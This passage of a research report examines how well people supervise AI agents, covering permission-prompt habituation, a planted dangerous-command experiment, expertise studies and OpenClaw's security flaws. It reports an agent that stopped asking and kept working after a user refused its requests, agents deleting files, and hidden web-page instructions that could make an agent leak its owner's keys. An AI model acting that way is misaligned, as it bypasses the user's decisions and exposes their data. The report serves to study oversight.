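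Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, combined three other studies that compared self-ratings with test scores and found a correlation of 0.055. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.047 to 0.156, so the true correlation could be zero. The exact figure is not very reliable, because all three studies came from one research programme and the largest, which was weighted most heavily, reported a correlation and a p-value that are inconsistent with each other. Still, none of the three found a correlation above 0.21.

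In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students used AI on a science task. Their ratings of their AI skill and of their ability to monitor their own thinking also failed to predict how they managed their use of the AI or how well they did.

Asking people about their habits may be more informative than asking about their skill. Verí describes a 13-item questionnaire by Lau and colleagues about checking AI's claims, wanting to understand them and reflecting on their use. In a fact-checking task with a GPT-based tool, people who scored higher judged more accurately whether claims were true. Similarly, in coding, asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than asking how sure they were.

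A knowledge test is better than a self-rating, but it leaves out much of supervision. According to Verí, scores on one 20-item test of generative AI knowledge predicted performance on tasks with AI better than self-rated proficiency did. Someone can know how language models work and still not look for the test results when an agent reports that all tests ran. Verí found no validated test for individuals that covers the whole job of supervising an agent, including limiting its access, checking its work independently and recovering from its mistakes. So an employer who wants to know how well people supervise agents has to watch them work, ideally on a task with a fault the employer already knows about.

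### Checking in everyday software development

Participants in an experiment know they are being studied and have one small program to look at. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 developers how they check agents in their normal jobs. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and all but one used agents several times a week.

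Much of the developers' effort came before the agent wrote any code. They listed things it must not delete, drew up a plan with it and split large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately. They rarely watched it work. This was probably reasonable because the agent finished each small piece quickly and the developer could then look at the result. Correcting an agent halfway through was also unreliable, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

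The developers did most of their checking at the end, and how much they did depended on what the code was for. One was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Another, who worked on part of a larger system, read and approved every line because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how it worked. This is a sensible way to divide limited time, provided nobody later puts the prototype to serious use.

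However, reading every line is slow. One developer compared reviewing an agent's code to reading somebody else's handwriting. Another needed quite a while just to change a font size, because the surrounding code was unfamiliar. When the developers found a fault and asked the agent to fix it, they felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else.

They therefore took shortcuts, which Dhanorkar and colleagues sort into four kinds.

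- Some developers relied on the agent's plan, but in the billing task a plan could correctly include subtracting refunds while the code ignored them.
- Some relied on passing tests. One argued that developers could ignore the code altogether if people took full responsibility for the tests, but the tests would then have to cover every requirement, including classes that run back to back.
- Many skimmed the code, the agent's reasoning or its summary of the changes. A quick look can show that a file is missing or that a function isn't needed, but a wrong rule inside a function is much harder to spot.
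- Some trusted the agent when they were working in an area they didn't know.

Dhanorkar and colleagues reasonably regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because no one could examine everything an agent produces. The shortcuts can still let faults through, but the interviews provide no data on how often this happened. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents handled shorter tasks than they do now. People may now split work into small pieces less often, because doing so gives up some of the benefit of an agent that can work alone for hours.

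Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is the most worrying shortcut, because people then check least where they are least able to notice a fault. One developer gave two agents the same request and felt safer when their answers agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake. Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted they weren't able to judge Go code.

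## Staying attentive through repeated approvals

Those developers did most of their checking after the agent had finished. That is too late for some actions, such as emailing a customer or deleting the only copy of a file, so many products make the agent ask for permission first.

The program that runs the agent compares each proposed action with a set of rules. It may let the agent read a file in the project folder without asking, but pause and show a permission prompt before running a command that deletes files. The person can usually allow the action once, refuse it, or choose "don't ask again", which allows similar actions in future. After a refusal, the agent often looks for another way to finish the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent then stopped asking and carried on working,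 and the user couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals.

Some approval prompts give people very little to base a decision on. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that some products ask only "Allow this action?", which leaves the user guessing, while others show the raw command, which usually helps only technical users. Even an expert can learn little from a routine-looking command such as "python3 setup.py", because it runs whatever code is in that file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both).

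### How approving becomes a habit

Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a day, reading a request properly takes 20 seconds, and one request in 2,000 is harmful. Reading everything would take 33 minutes a day, or about 11 hours for each harmful request found. That is too long if the harm would take only an hour to repair, but well worth it if the request would wipe a company's customer records. A person who stops reading gets little warning when this is a mistake, because in this example there is a 78% chance that their first 500 unread approvals include nothing harmful.

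Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated signal, and automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a machine that has usually worked well. Permission prompts encourage both because the message looks much the same each time and the agent's requests nearly always turn out fine.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

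People also give some requests more attention than others. In the survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they hadn't expected. This is sensible when time is limited, but it depends on the prompt making the danger visible. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, doesn't show whether the script is dangerous.

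Other users turn off the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, start in a mode that skips permission checks. About 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands run on the command line.

Users approve 97% of the requests Claude Code makes for permission. That doesn't show that they aren't reading the requests, because a careful person would approve just as many if 97% were fine. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, so this is weak evidence that users read each request carefully. To distinguish careful approval from reflex, a researcher has to plant a request that a careful person would refuse.

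### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic showed a clearly dangerous command to 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor had hired for a coding study. Partway through each session, the command replaced the real one in a single permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

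Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic compared them with the automatic check in Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier that blocks actions it judges to be destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people refused 6 that the check allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

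| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That catch rate is 76 percentage points higher than the person's alone and 0.6 points higher than the check's alone.

The person adds so little partly because testers and the check tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If their misses had been unrelated, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, instead of 6. Perhaps some commands showed fewer signs of danger, so both were more likely to miss them.

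Testers also did worse later in a session. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fading attention is a likelier cause than lack of knowledge, since people don't forget within an hour what a dangerous command looks like. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. Unless the study randomized when that command appeared, part of the fall could reflect who reached 50 prompts, because people who click without reading get there faster.

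Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the command, so habit formed during the session can explain little of that. Some testers may not have recognised the danger. Others may have read the command and reasonably concluded that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. Developers working on their own projects have more to lose and might refuse more often. But the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

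Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment in its announcement that auto mode would become the default, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often the check stops harmless work. A check that blocked every command would score 100% but be useless. Still, people would have to be more than six times as careful as these testers to match the check on these commands.

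### When harmful requests are common

People supervise much better when more of the agent's actions should be blocked. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people without software backgrounds, who supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions in one day of email, travel and errands. Seven actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

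That is more than four times the refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment, though the studies differ in several ways. Seven requests in 18 deserved a refusal, so participants had a reason to keep reading. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money. The study took about 11 minutes, which left little time for boredom, and it began by asking participants how they wanted an assistant to handle spending, messages, deletion and private data. The unwanted actions were also milder than a dangerous command. For example, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Comparing the two studies therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from harmful requests being rare.

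Yan's experiment also provides evidence on an assumption behind the 89.6% figure, that people behave the same with an automatic check as they do without one. They might relax because they trust the check, or concentrate better because it leaves them with fewer prompts. In a second group, a model automatically approved 8 of the required actions and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 unwanted ones, so most of the prompts participants saw deserved a refusal. They approved 46.1% of the unwanted actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed everything. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the shorter list made people stricter.

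### Better strategy or complacency

People change how they supervise over months of use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code gave it full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

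Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes off course. On this view, someone who checks the work every few minutes and stops the agent at the right moment may supervise better than someone who clicks through 80 prompts. This fits with developers telling Dhanorkar and colleagues that they put their effort into the plan and the finished result.

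People may instead have grown tired of the prompts, and the rise in interruptions doesn't rule this out. When Claude sorted the reasons for a large sample of interruptions, the most common was that the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users can interrupt for either reason without watching for dangerous actions. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that everyone starts with manual approval because it is the default. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, and they may have been more trusting from the start.

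When an agent proposes a change to shared software, a person normally reviews it before it goes in. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such proposals, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 in people's first reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient in general.

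Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation. They argue that reviewers who had good reason to trust the agents more would approve more often but keep inspecting just as closely. But comments record complaints about the code, so a reviewer who still reads every line will comment less if the code improves. The agents were updated during the study, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. They found that approval tracked the number of reviews a person had done more closely than it tracked the date, which is some evidence that better agents aren't the whole explanation. Among reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and 20% didn't change.

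Both readings may be true of the same person. An experienced user may quickly notice an agent fixing the wrong bug, yet miss the one command in thousands that deletes a database. Interrupting works for the wrong bug because the agent spends minutes on it, but a deletion can finish in a second, before anyone can stop it. The evidence therefore supports a change of strategy more strongly for ordinary mistakes than for rare, irreversible ones. A direct test would plant harmful actions in agent sessions run by new and experienced users, each with their usual settings, and compare how many each group stopped.

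### Whether some people stay more attentive

The 13.6% refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment could mean that roughly one person in seven is always careful and everyone else never is, or that everyone has about a one-in-seven chance of being alert at any given moment. Testing each person with a single dangerous command can't distinguish these explanations. With two commands, 13.6% of people would refuse both in the first case, but only 1.8% in the second. An employer could deal with the first problem by choosing the right supervisors, while the second would call for changes to the work itself.

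Older research on automation suggests that some differences in how well people work with it are lasting. Brady, Shermadou and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*, combined earlier studies for the US Air Force, which wanted to know whom to select for jobs with highly automated systems. Performance with automation correlated at 0.52 with spatial ability, 0.43 with working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a short time) and 0.33 with self-rated control of attention. Working memory therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in performance, which is useful for selection but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

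These figures don't apply directly to permission prompts. Many of the studies were small and had people track vehicles or targets in simulators. Spatial ability helps with tracking, but presumably much less with reading a command. Brady and colleagues also found too few comparable studies to estimate who is prone to complacency, the trait that matters most here. Conscientiousness, which an employer might expect to protect against complacency, was associated with better performance on monitoring tasks but slightly worse performance on multitasking.

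*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two US Army experiments on complacency. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while a software agent suggested route changes, some of them wrong. When participants had information only about their current route, seeing the agent's reasons made them less likely to accept bad suggestions, although extra information that left the situation ambiguous undid some of the benefit. When they also had information about the alternative route, seeing the reasons made little difference, and differences between individuals became more noticeable. Better explanations may therefore help some supervisors more than others. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) similarly suggests that how well people use information about an automated system's workings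 depends on how well they can direct their attention.

Supervising an agent while doing other work also takes multitasking ability. *How Multi-Tasking Ability Impacts Performance, Workload, Situation Awareness, Stress and Trust* (2026) examined this ability in simulated air traffic control, where participants supervised automation that sometimes made mistakes. It investigated whether good multitaskers benefit more or less from automation than poor ones, and whether they lose more or less awareness of what is going on. People who struggle to multitask may benefit most when a machine takes over a task, but they may also have the least attention left to notice its errors. Greenwell-Barnden's doctoral thesis, *Less is More* (2023), had pursued the same idea because research on automation usually focuses on which kind suits a task and neglects the person using it.

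Multitasking may itself depend on a more basic ability to keep hold of a goal and ignore distractions. *Beyond Working Memory Capacity*, a review of research on cognitive abilities, argues that this ability matters more for success than how much people can hold in mind. Someone who gets a permission prompt in the middle of other work needs much the same ability. But Pak (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, cautions that the classic findings about automation all come from trained operators in narrow fields. It is an open question whether they hold for the untrained people who now use generative AI for almost anything.

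## How much people differ, and why it matters for total harm

Giving good instructions, noticing faults and staying attentive could all depend on one underlying ability, or they could be separate skills. This affects how much harm people fail to catch. Suppose 20% of people instruct an agent poorly and 20% tend to miss its faults. If both skills depend on the same ability, the same 20% are weak at both. If the skills are unrelated, only 4% are weak at both, and most people who give a poor instruction would notice the faults that result.

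The evidence so far is mixed on whether supervising AI agents depends on a general skill. Weidmann, Xu and Deming found a link between how well people lead AI teammates and how well they lead people, which suggests that it does. But Riedl and Weidmann could separate people's ability when working with AI from their ability when working alone, and programming skill seemed to help people find silent defects, but experience with agents did not.

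These experiments can't show whether machine fluency goes together with noticing faults, because each tested a different part of supervision on different people. A researcher would have to give the same people both kinds of task and check whether their scores are correlated. Two larger studies come a little closer, since they cover whole pieces of work.

### Expertise in 400,000 coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. A model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the transcripts (no researcher did) and rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the ratings on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round.

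The rating applies to the task, not the person, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce and catch the month-end case it gets wrong.

The same model judged how each session ended. A session was a verified success if the user did what they set out to do and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests or a saved change to the code. A session hit trouble if there were clear signs of failure, such as errors, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. A session was abandoned if it hit trouble, failed and produced no code.

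| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

These rates compare sessions matched on kind of work, subject, month, estimated value and whether the user worked in software. Most of the gain comes from getting past the novice stage, and experts did only slightly better than intermediate users.

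The figures for sessions that ran into trouble are harder to interpret. Experts ran into trouble less often, and the tasks where they did were worth about twice as much on average as the tasks where novices did. Valuable tasks are probably harder to recover, which would make the experts' advantage look too small. But the novices who ran into trouble on routine tasks may have been the ones struggling most, which would make the advantage look too large.

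Occupation mattered much less than expertise at the task. People in software-related jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, and everyone else in about 26%. In sessions that produced code, each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software group. Managers did slightly better than software engineers. They may be good at delegating, or they may be more likely to tell Claude when they got what they wanted, which also counts as evidence of success.

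Because one model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, the link between them may be partly artificial. A user who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert, and if the tests pass, the results also count as evidence of success. A smooth session may also make its user look competent, since Claude has little to correct. Partial success, which requires no hard evidence, still differs by level of expertise, but the model rated that too. Anthropic reports that the model's classifications agreed with a stronger model's on the majority of sessions, which leaves room for considerable error.

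A bigger limitation for supervision is that verified success doesn't measure how often people catch an agent's mistakes. The billing program that ignored refunds passed its tests, so a session that produced it could easily count as a verified success. Anthropic also couldn't see what happened to the code after the session.

Expertise also changes how much there is to supervise. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Experts therefore have about five times as much to read per prompt, and if they skip it, they miss more than twice as many actions as a novice who does the same.

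### Employees who made the agent's work worse

Anthropic had no record of what Claude would have achieved without its users. KPMG's *AI is redefining career success. Empower your talent to thrive* describes a study that also tested AI working alone. The accounting and consulting firm and the University of Texas at Austin tested 523 KPMG employees in the US who had been there for less than 18 months. Experienced managers designed the tasks, which included analysing financial information, identifying risks and making recommendations. An AI agent did each task alone, and the researchers compared its report with those employees produced using AI.

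About half of the employees (50.1%) did better than the agent alone, 25.8% did about as well, and 24.1% (roughly 126 people) did worse. The firm would have got better reports if the agent had worked without that last group.

Standard measures of skill didn't identify the employees who did worse than the agent. McCombs School of Business' *Shaping Early-Career Success in the Age of AI* reports that these employees matched the best performers on critical thinking, domain knowledge and AI literacy. Employees who did about as well as the agent scored lowest. They mostly accepted its already competent work with little scrutiny.

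The employees who did worse than the agent had examined its work, but they often raised irrelevant issues or steered the agent in the wrong direction. Suppose an agent correctly treats a client's insurance payout as a one-off, but the employee insists on counting it as ordinary revenue. The agent complies, and next year's forecast is too high. An employer who judged supervision by the number of comments would rate this employee above a colleague who accepted the agent's correct report unread.

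The best performers framed the problem for the agent, decided how to judge the result and refined it over several rounds. The true size of the differences between the three groups is less clear. An agent can write a better or worse report from the same request, so luck must have put some employees in a higher or lower group than their skill warranted. KPMG also helps clients redesign training for work with AI, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that training can close the gap.

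### Why expertise mattered in only one of the studies

Experts achieved verified success in Claude Code about twice as often as novices. At KPMG, domain knowledge didn't distinguish the best performers from the worst, though this conflicts less with the Claude Code result than it seems to.

One reason is that KPMG's employees probably included few complete novices, since they had all passed the firm's hiring process and worked on tasks typical of their stage. Among Claude Code users rated intermediate or higher, verified success ranged only from 28% to 33%. If most of the KPMG employees were at a similar level, extra knowledge should have made little difference to them.

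The studies also measured expertise differently. KPMG measured what people knew separately from how they worked, while Anthropic used a model to infer expertise from behaviour, including how precisely people gave directions and what they asked Claude to check. Those behaviours are close to what KPMG calls applied skills (planning the task, monitoring the output and combining it with one's own judgement), and KPMG reports that these skills distinguished its best performers. Both studies may therefore have found that once people know enough to follow the work, how they use the agent matters more than how much else they know.

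The methods could still give conflicting results for a user who confidently gives wrong corrections. A model based on who corrects whom might classify that user as an expert, while KPMG's comparison would show that the agent did better without the corrections. To resolve this, researchers could test users' knowledge beforehand, have them all supervise the same agent on the same tasks, plant faults in some of its work, and run the agent alone for comparison.

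The evidence so far is consistent with at least two abilities, knowing the subject well enough and directing an agent's work on it. There is little evidence on whether someone who directs an agent well in one subject would also do so in another, because Anthropic's data contain only 1.7 sessions per person on average and KPMG gave employees work from their own field. Neither study tested how well people stay attentive through hours of approvals.

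### Limits that nearly everyone shares

Even when people differ a great deal, most failures can remain if everyone does as well as the best group. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed 61% of silent defects overall, and the small group of advanced programmers missed 43%. If everyone had matched that group, about 70% of the misses would have remained.

In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, professional testers approved 86% of the commands overall and about 83% even early in their sessions, when they were most alert. If they had stayed that alert throughout, 96% of the approvals would have remained. This comparison is between times in a session, so it doesn't rule out that a few testers were far more careful than the rest.

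Ordinary workers also rarely make heavy corrections to AI's work. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,106 employed adults. They used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits, and substantially reworked or redid 5%. They left only 6% unchanged, so they usually looked closely enough to alter something. But a light edit can follow a careful check of good work, and the survey couldn't measure how many faults remained.

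### Skills in the wider population

Programmers and new recruits at a large accounting firm are a narrow sample of the people who may end up using an agent. Surveys of the whole population show a wider range of skill, although they didn't involve agents.

The most relevant of these skills is probably adaptive problem solving, which means reaching a goal even when the situation changes along the way. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports test results for people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. In the participating OECD members, an average of 29% of adults scored at Level 1 or below. At Level 1, people can solve simple problems with a few steps and one clearly stated goal.

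Another 38.5% were at Level 2, where people can handle obvious changes that come one at a time. Only 5% reached Level 4, which involves adapting to changes that are unexpected and not obvious. A supervisor faces this kind of change when an agent switches plans halfway through a long task and mentions it only in its log.

Scores varied more within countries than between them. The average gap between a country's top and bottom tenths was at least 119 points, while Finland and Japan, the highest-scoring countries, averaged 58 points more than Chile, the lowest. People aged 25 to 34 scored highest, and people aged 55 to 65 scored lowest. Men and women differed by only 2 points.

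Adults with a university-educated parent scored 42 points higher on average than adults whose parents had not finished upper secondary school. This gap is large, but it does not predict any one person's score well. The standard deviation was 47 points. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with that spread, and we randomly pick one person from each group, the person with less-educated parents would score higher about a quarter of the time.

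Basic computer skills also vary widely. According to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026), 93% of people in the EU used the internet every week in 2025, but 40% lacked basic digital skills. Even in the Netherlands, which had the best result, 16% lacked them. Young people's skills vary too. According to Eurostat figures in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus trails EU average in young people's digital skills* (2026), almost three quarters of people aged 16 to 24 had at least basic skills, with national shares ranging from 52.8% in Bulgaria to 92.1% in Denmark.

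A survey by the UK's science and technology department (DSIT, 2026) found that 76% of adults felt able to complete most digital tasks without difficulty, compared with 13% of those aged 85 or over. However, people's ratings of their own ability have proved a poor guide to their measured skill with AI.

Weak digital skills might matter less with an agent than with ordinary software. Someone who can't find the right menu can still tell an agent what they want. But when the agent asks to overwrite a folder, that person may find it harder to judge the request than someone who could have done the job themselves.

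### Who uses agents

Total harm also depends on who uses agents, because a person who never uses one can't let its mistakes through. In a March 2026 survey of 2,021 US adults, Ipsos (2026) found that 9% of people who had used AI in the past week had ever used a system that completed tasks autonomously. That is 4–5% of all adults, or more if some people used an agent without realising it.

Anyone can download the individual responses to this survey from Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) and break them down by group. But 9% of the 1,032 AI users is only about 93 people, too few to reliably compare many ages, incomes and levels of education.

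Better figures exist for the use of chatbots and AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans 50 and older don’t use chatbots* (2026) reports that 66% of US adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 23% of those 65 or over. Eurostat found a similar decline with age in the use of generative AI, from 65% of people aged 16 to 24 to 14% of those aged 55 to 74.

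AI use also rises with income and education. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) gives US Census Bureau figures from June 2025 on whether anyone in a household had recently used AI. The share was 40.2% for incomes under $25,000 and 76.7% for incomes of $150,000 or more. It was 29.6% for people who hadn't completed high school and 55.8% for people with some college education.

The evidence on agents is less direct. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the software tools that agents work with, cites research that found higher use of chatbots and agents in countries with a higher GDP per person. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) collected about 888,000 "skill" files, in which people had published instructions for an agent to do a particular kind of work, and measured how closely the files resembled the tasks in each occupation.

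Programmers' tasks matched the files most closely and oral surgeons' tasks least closely. Better-paid occupations matched more closely among those that require a bachelor's degree or less, but less closely among those that require a master's degree or more, perhaps because such work is hard to write down in advance. However, a programmer may have written the file that matches a financial analyst's task. The study therefore shows what kinds of work people have prepared agents to do, but provides much less evidence about who supervises them.

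If agent use follows the same pattern as chatbot use, many of the people likely to find supervision hardest don't yet use agents much, but that may change. Edelman (2026), in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports that the share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Agents built into phones or email programs would also reach people who never sought them out.

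None of these surveys measured a catch rate, either for the population or for any age, education or income group. They also don't show whether the people who run agents most catch the fewest harmful actions.

### Adding up the harm

Total harm depends on how many people are in each group, how much risk they run and how much of it they stop. If every harmful action does the same damage, the average harm per user is:

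$$H = \sum_g s_g \times e_g \times (1 - c_g)$$

Each group $g$ makes up a share $s_g$ of users and has a catch rate $c_g$. Its exposure, $e_g$, is the number of harmful actions that a typical member's agent attempts in a given period.

Suppose 90% of users catch half of all harmful actions, and their exposure is 1. The other 10% catch only 5% and have an exposure of 5. Then:

$$H = 0.9 \times 1 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 5 \times 0.95 = 0.45 + 0.475 = 0.925$$

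One user in ten accounts for about half of the harm (51%), more because of their high exposure than their low catch rate. These users would account for 17% of the harm if they ran only the ordinary risk, and 36% if they still ran five times that risk but caught half of the harmful actions.

The numbers are invented, but a fivefold difference in exposure is easy to imagine. One person might use agents five times as often as another, or give them wider access. The choice of model alone could also produce a difference that large, since Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about five times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra in Gray Swan's tests.

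Raising the catch rate of the high-risk tenth from 5% to 50% would cut total harm by 24%. Halving their exposure alone would cut it by 26%, and doing both would cut it by 38%. Raising everyone else's catch rate from 50% to 75% would also cut it by 24%, but would require training nine times as many people.

Training and lower exposure remove almost the same amount of harm here only because of the numbers chosen. Halving a group's exposure always halves its harm. To match that, training has to halve the share of harmful actions the group lets through, here from 95% to 47.5%. Whether it can depends on how many harmful actions a typical supervisor catches. The table assumes that training raises the high-risk tenth to the catch rate of the other 90% of supervisors, and shows the results for different values of that rate.

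| Catch rate of the other 90% | Share of harm from the high-risk tenth | Fall in harm if the tenth catch up | Fall in harm if their exposure halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 38% | 4% | 19% |
| 50% | 51% | 24% | 26% |
| 95% | 91% | 87% | 46% |

The 15% row is close to the professional testers' results with dangerous commands. When typical users catch so little, raising the weakest users to their level achieves almost nothing, and reducing exposure works much better. Raising the weakest users to the typical level helps most on tasks where typical users already do well.

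Multiplying average exposure by the average share of harmful actions that people let through can underestimate harm. In the original example, the average exposure is 1.4 and people let through 54.5% of harmful actions on average. Multiplying these gives a harm of 0.76, but the true figure is 0.925, because the people with the highest exposure also catch the least. An estimate that combined separate surveys of skill and use would make this mistake. If the heaviest users were also the most careful, the estimate would be too high instead.

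The high-risk tenth could just as well be skilled developers who run agents all day with the permission prompts switched off as elderly or inexperienced people. These developers may have all the ability they need, but they can't stop a harmful action at a prompt they never see. A course on recognising dangerous commands wouldn't change that.

The formula leaves out differences in severity. A payroll clerk whose agent can pay 2,000 people may contribute more to total harm than a hundred users whose agents can only misfile emails. One can account for this by multiplying each group's exposure by the average damage per harmful action.

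The formula also treats exposure and catch rate as independent, although people may pay less attention when harmful requests become rarer. That is a weak reason not to reduce exposure for people who already catch very little. Even if halving the exposure of the high-risk tenth made them stop catching anything, total harm would still fall by 24%.

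## How careless and deliberate misuse arise

The harmful actions in that total can come from very different behaviour. One person gives an agent full access to a computer and forgets about it. Another would never lie on a form, but tells an agent to fill it in "to our advantage". A criminal sets out to rob a company and has an agent do the parts that are too difficult for them. Skill at supervision should help against carelessness. It is less obvious that this skill makes anyone more honest, and it might make the criminal more successful.

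### An agent that people queued for

OpenClaw is a free AI agent created by the developer Peter Steinberger. It runs on the user's computer, with access to files, email and other programs, and takes orders through chat apps such as WhatsApp. In March 2026, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, it became the fastest-growing open-source project in history. On 6 March, nearly 1,000 people queued with laptops and hard drives outside the headquarters of the technology company Tencent in Shenzhen to have engineers install it for free. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu also let customers set it up in the cloud with one click, and a district government in Shenzhen announced subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $290,000) for projects based on it.

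Four days after the queue, China's national cyber emergency team warned that OpenClaw's default security settings were "extremely fragile" (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*). OpenClaw could read local files, call outside services and install extensions, so an attacker who got in could easily take control of the whole system. An attacker could also hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that read the page might give away keys stored on its owner's device.

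Some of the danger was public knowledge before the queue formed. CGTN reports that in February researchers found more than 40,000 copies of OpenClaw exposed on the public internet, over 60% of which had flaws that could let a hacker take control. The OpenClaw team patched over 40 flaws that month, but users had to install the patches to be protected. Someone who needed an engineer to set up the program may not know how to update it, or that they should.

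A difficult installation keeps out many people who know little about computers. If an engineer installs the agent for them, they still have to decide which files it may read, which extensions to trust and when to update. Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, interviewed Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who warned that people could give the agent more authority than they realise. A small mistake in the permissions can become serious because the agent decides when to use each of its abilities and how to combine them. For example, an agent that visits a restaurant's reservation page may also have access to a calendar full of personal information. OpenClaw's documentation covers security, but Shea-Blymyer thought most average users were unlikely to fully understand the problems.

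Users contributed to the risk by running the agent on computers that held their private files and keeping the default settings. The agent could also mistake text planted by a stranger for an instruction from its owner. The developers had chosen weak defaults, and the cloud companies let people run the program without ever looking at its settings.

It is hard to say how careless the people in the queue were. Someone who lets a Tencent engineer install a program has some reason to believe the settings are safe, and may be taking more care than someone who installs it alone at home. The 40,000 exposed copies also date from before the queue, when hobbyists and developers made up much of OpenClaw's following, so many of those copies probably belonged to people with technical skills. An exposed copy gives attackers an opportunity, but the count doesn't measure how many owners came to harm.

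### A database deleted in nine seconds

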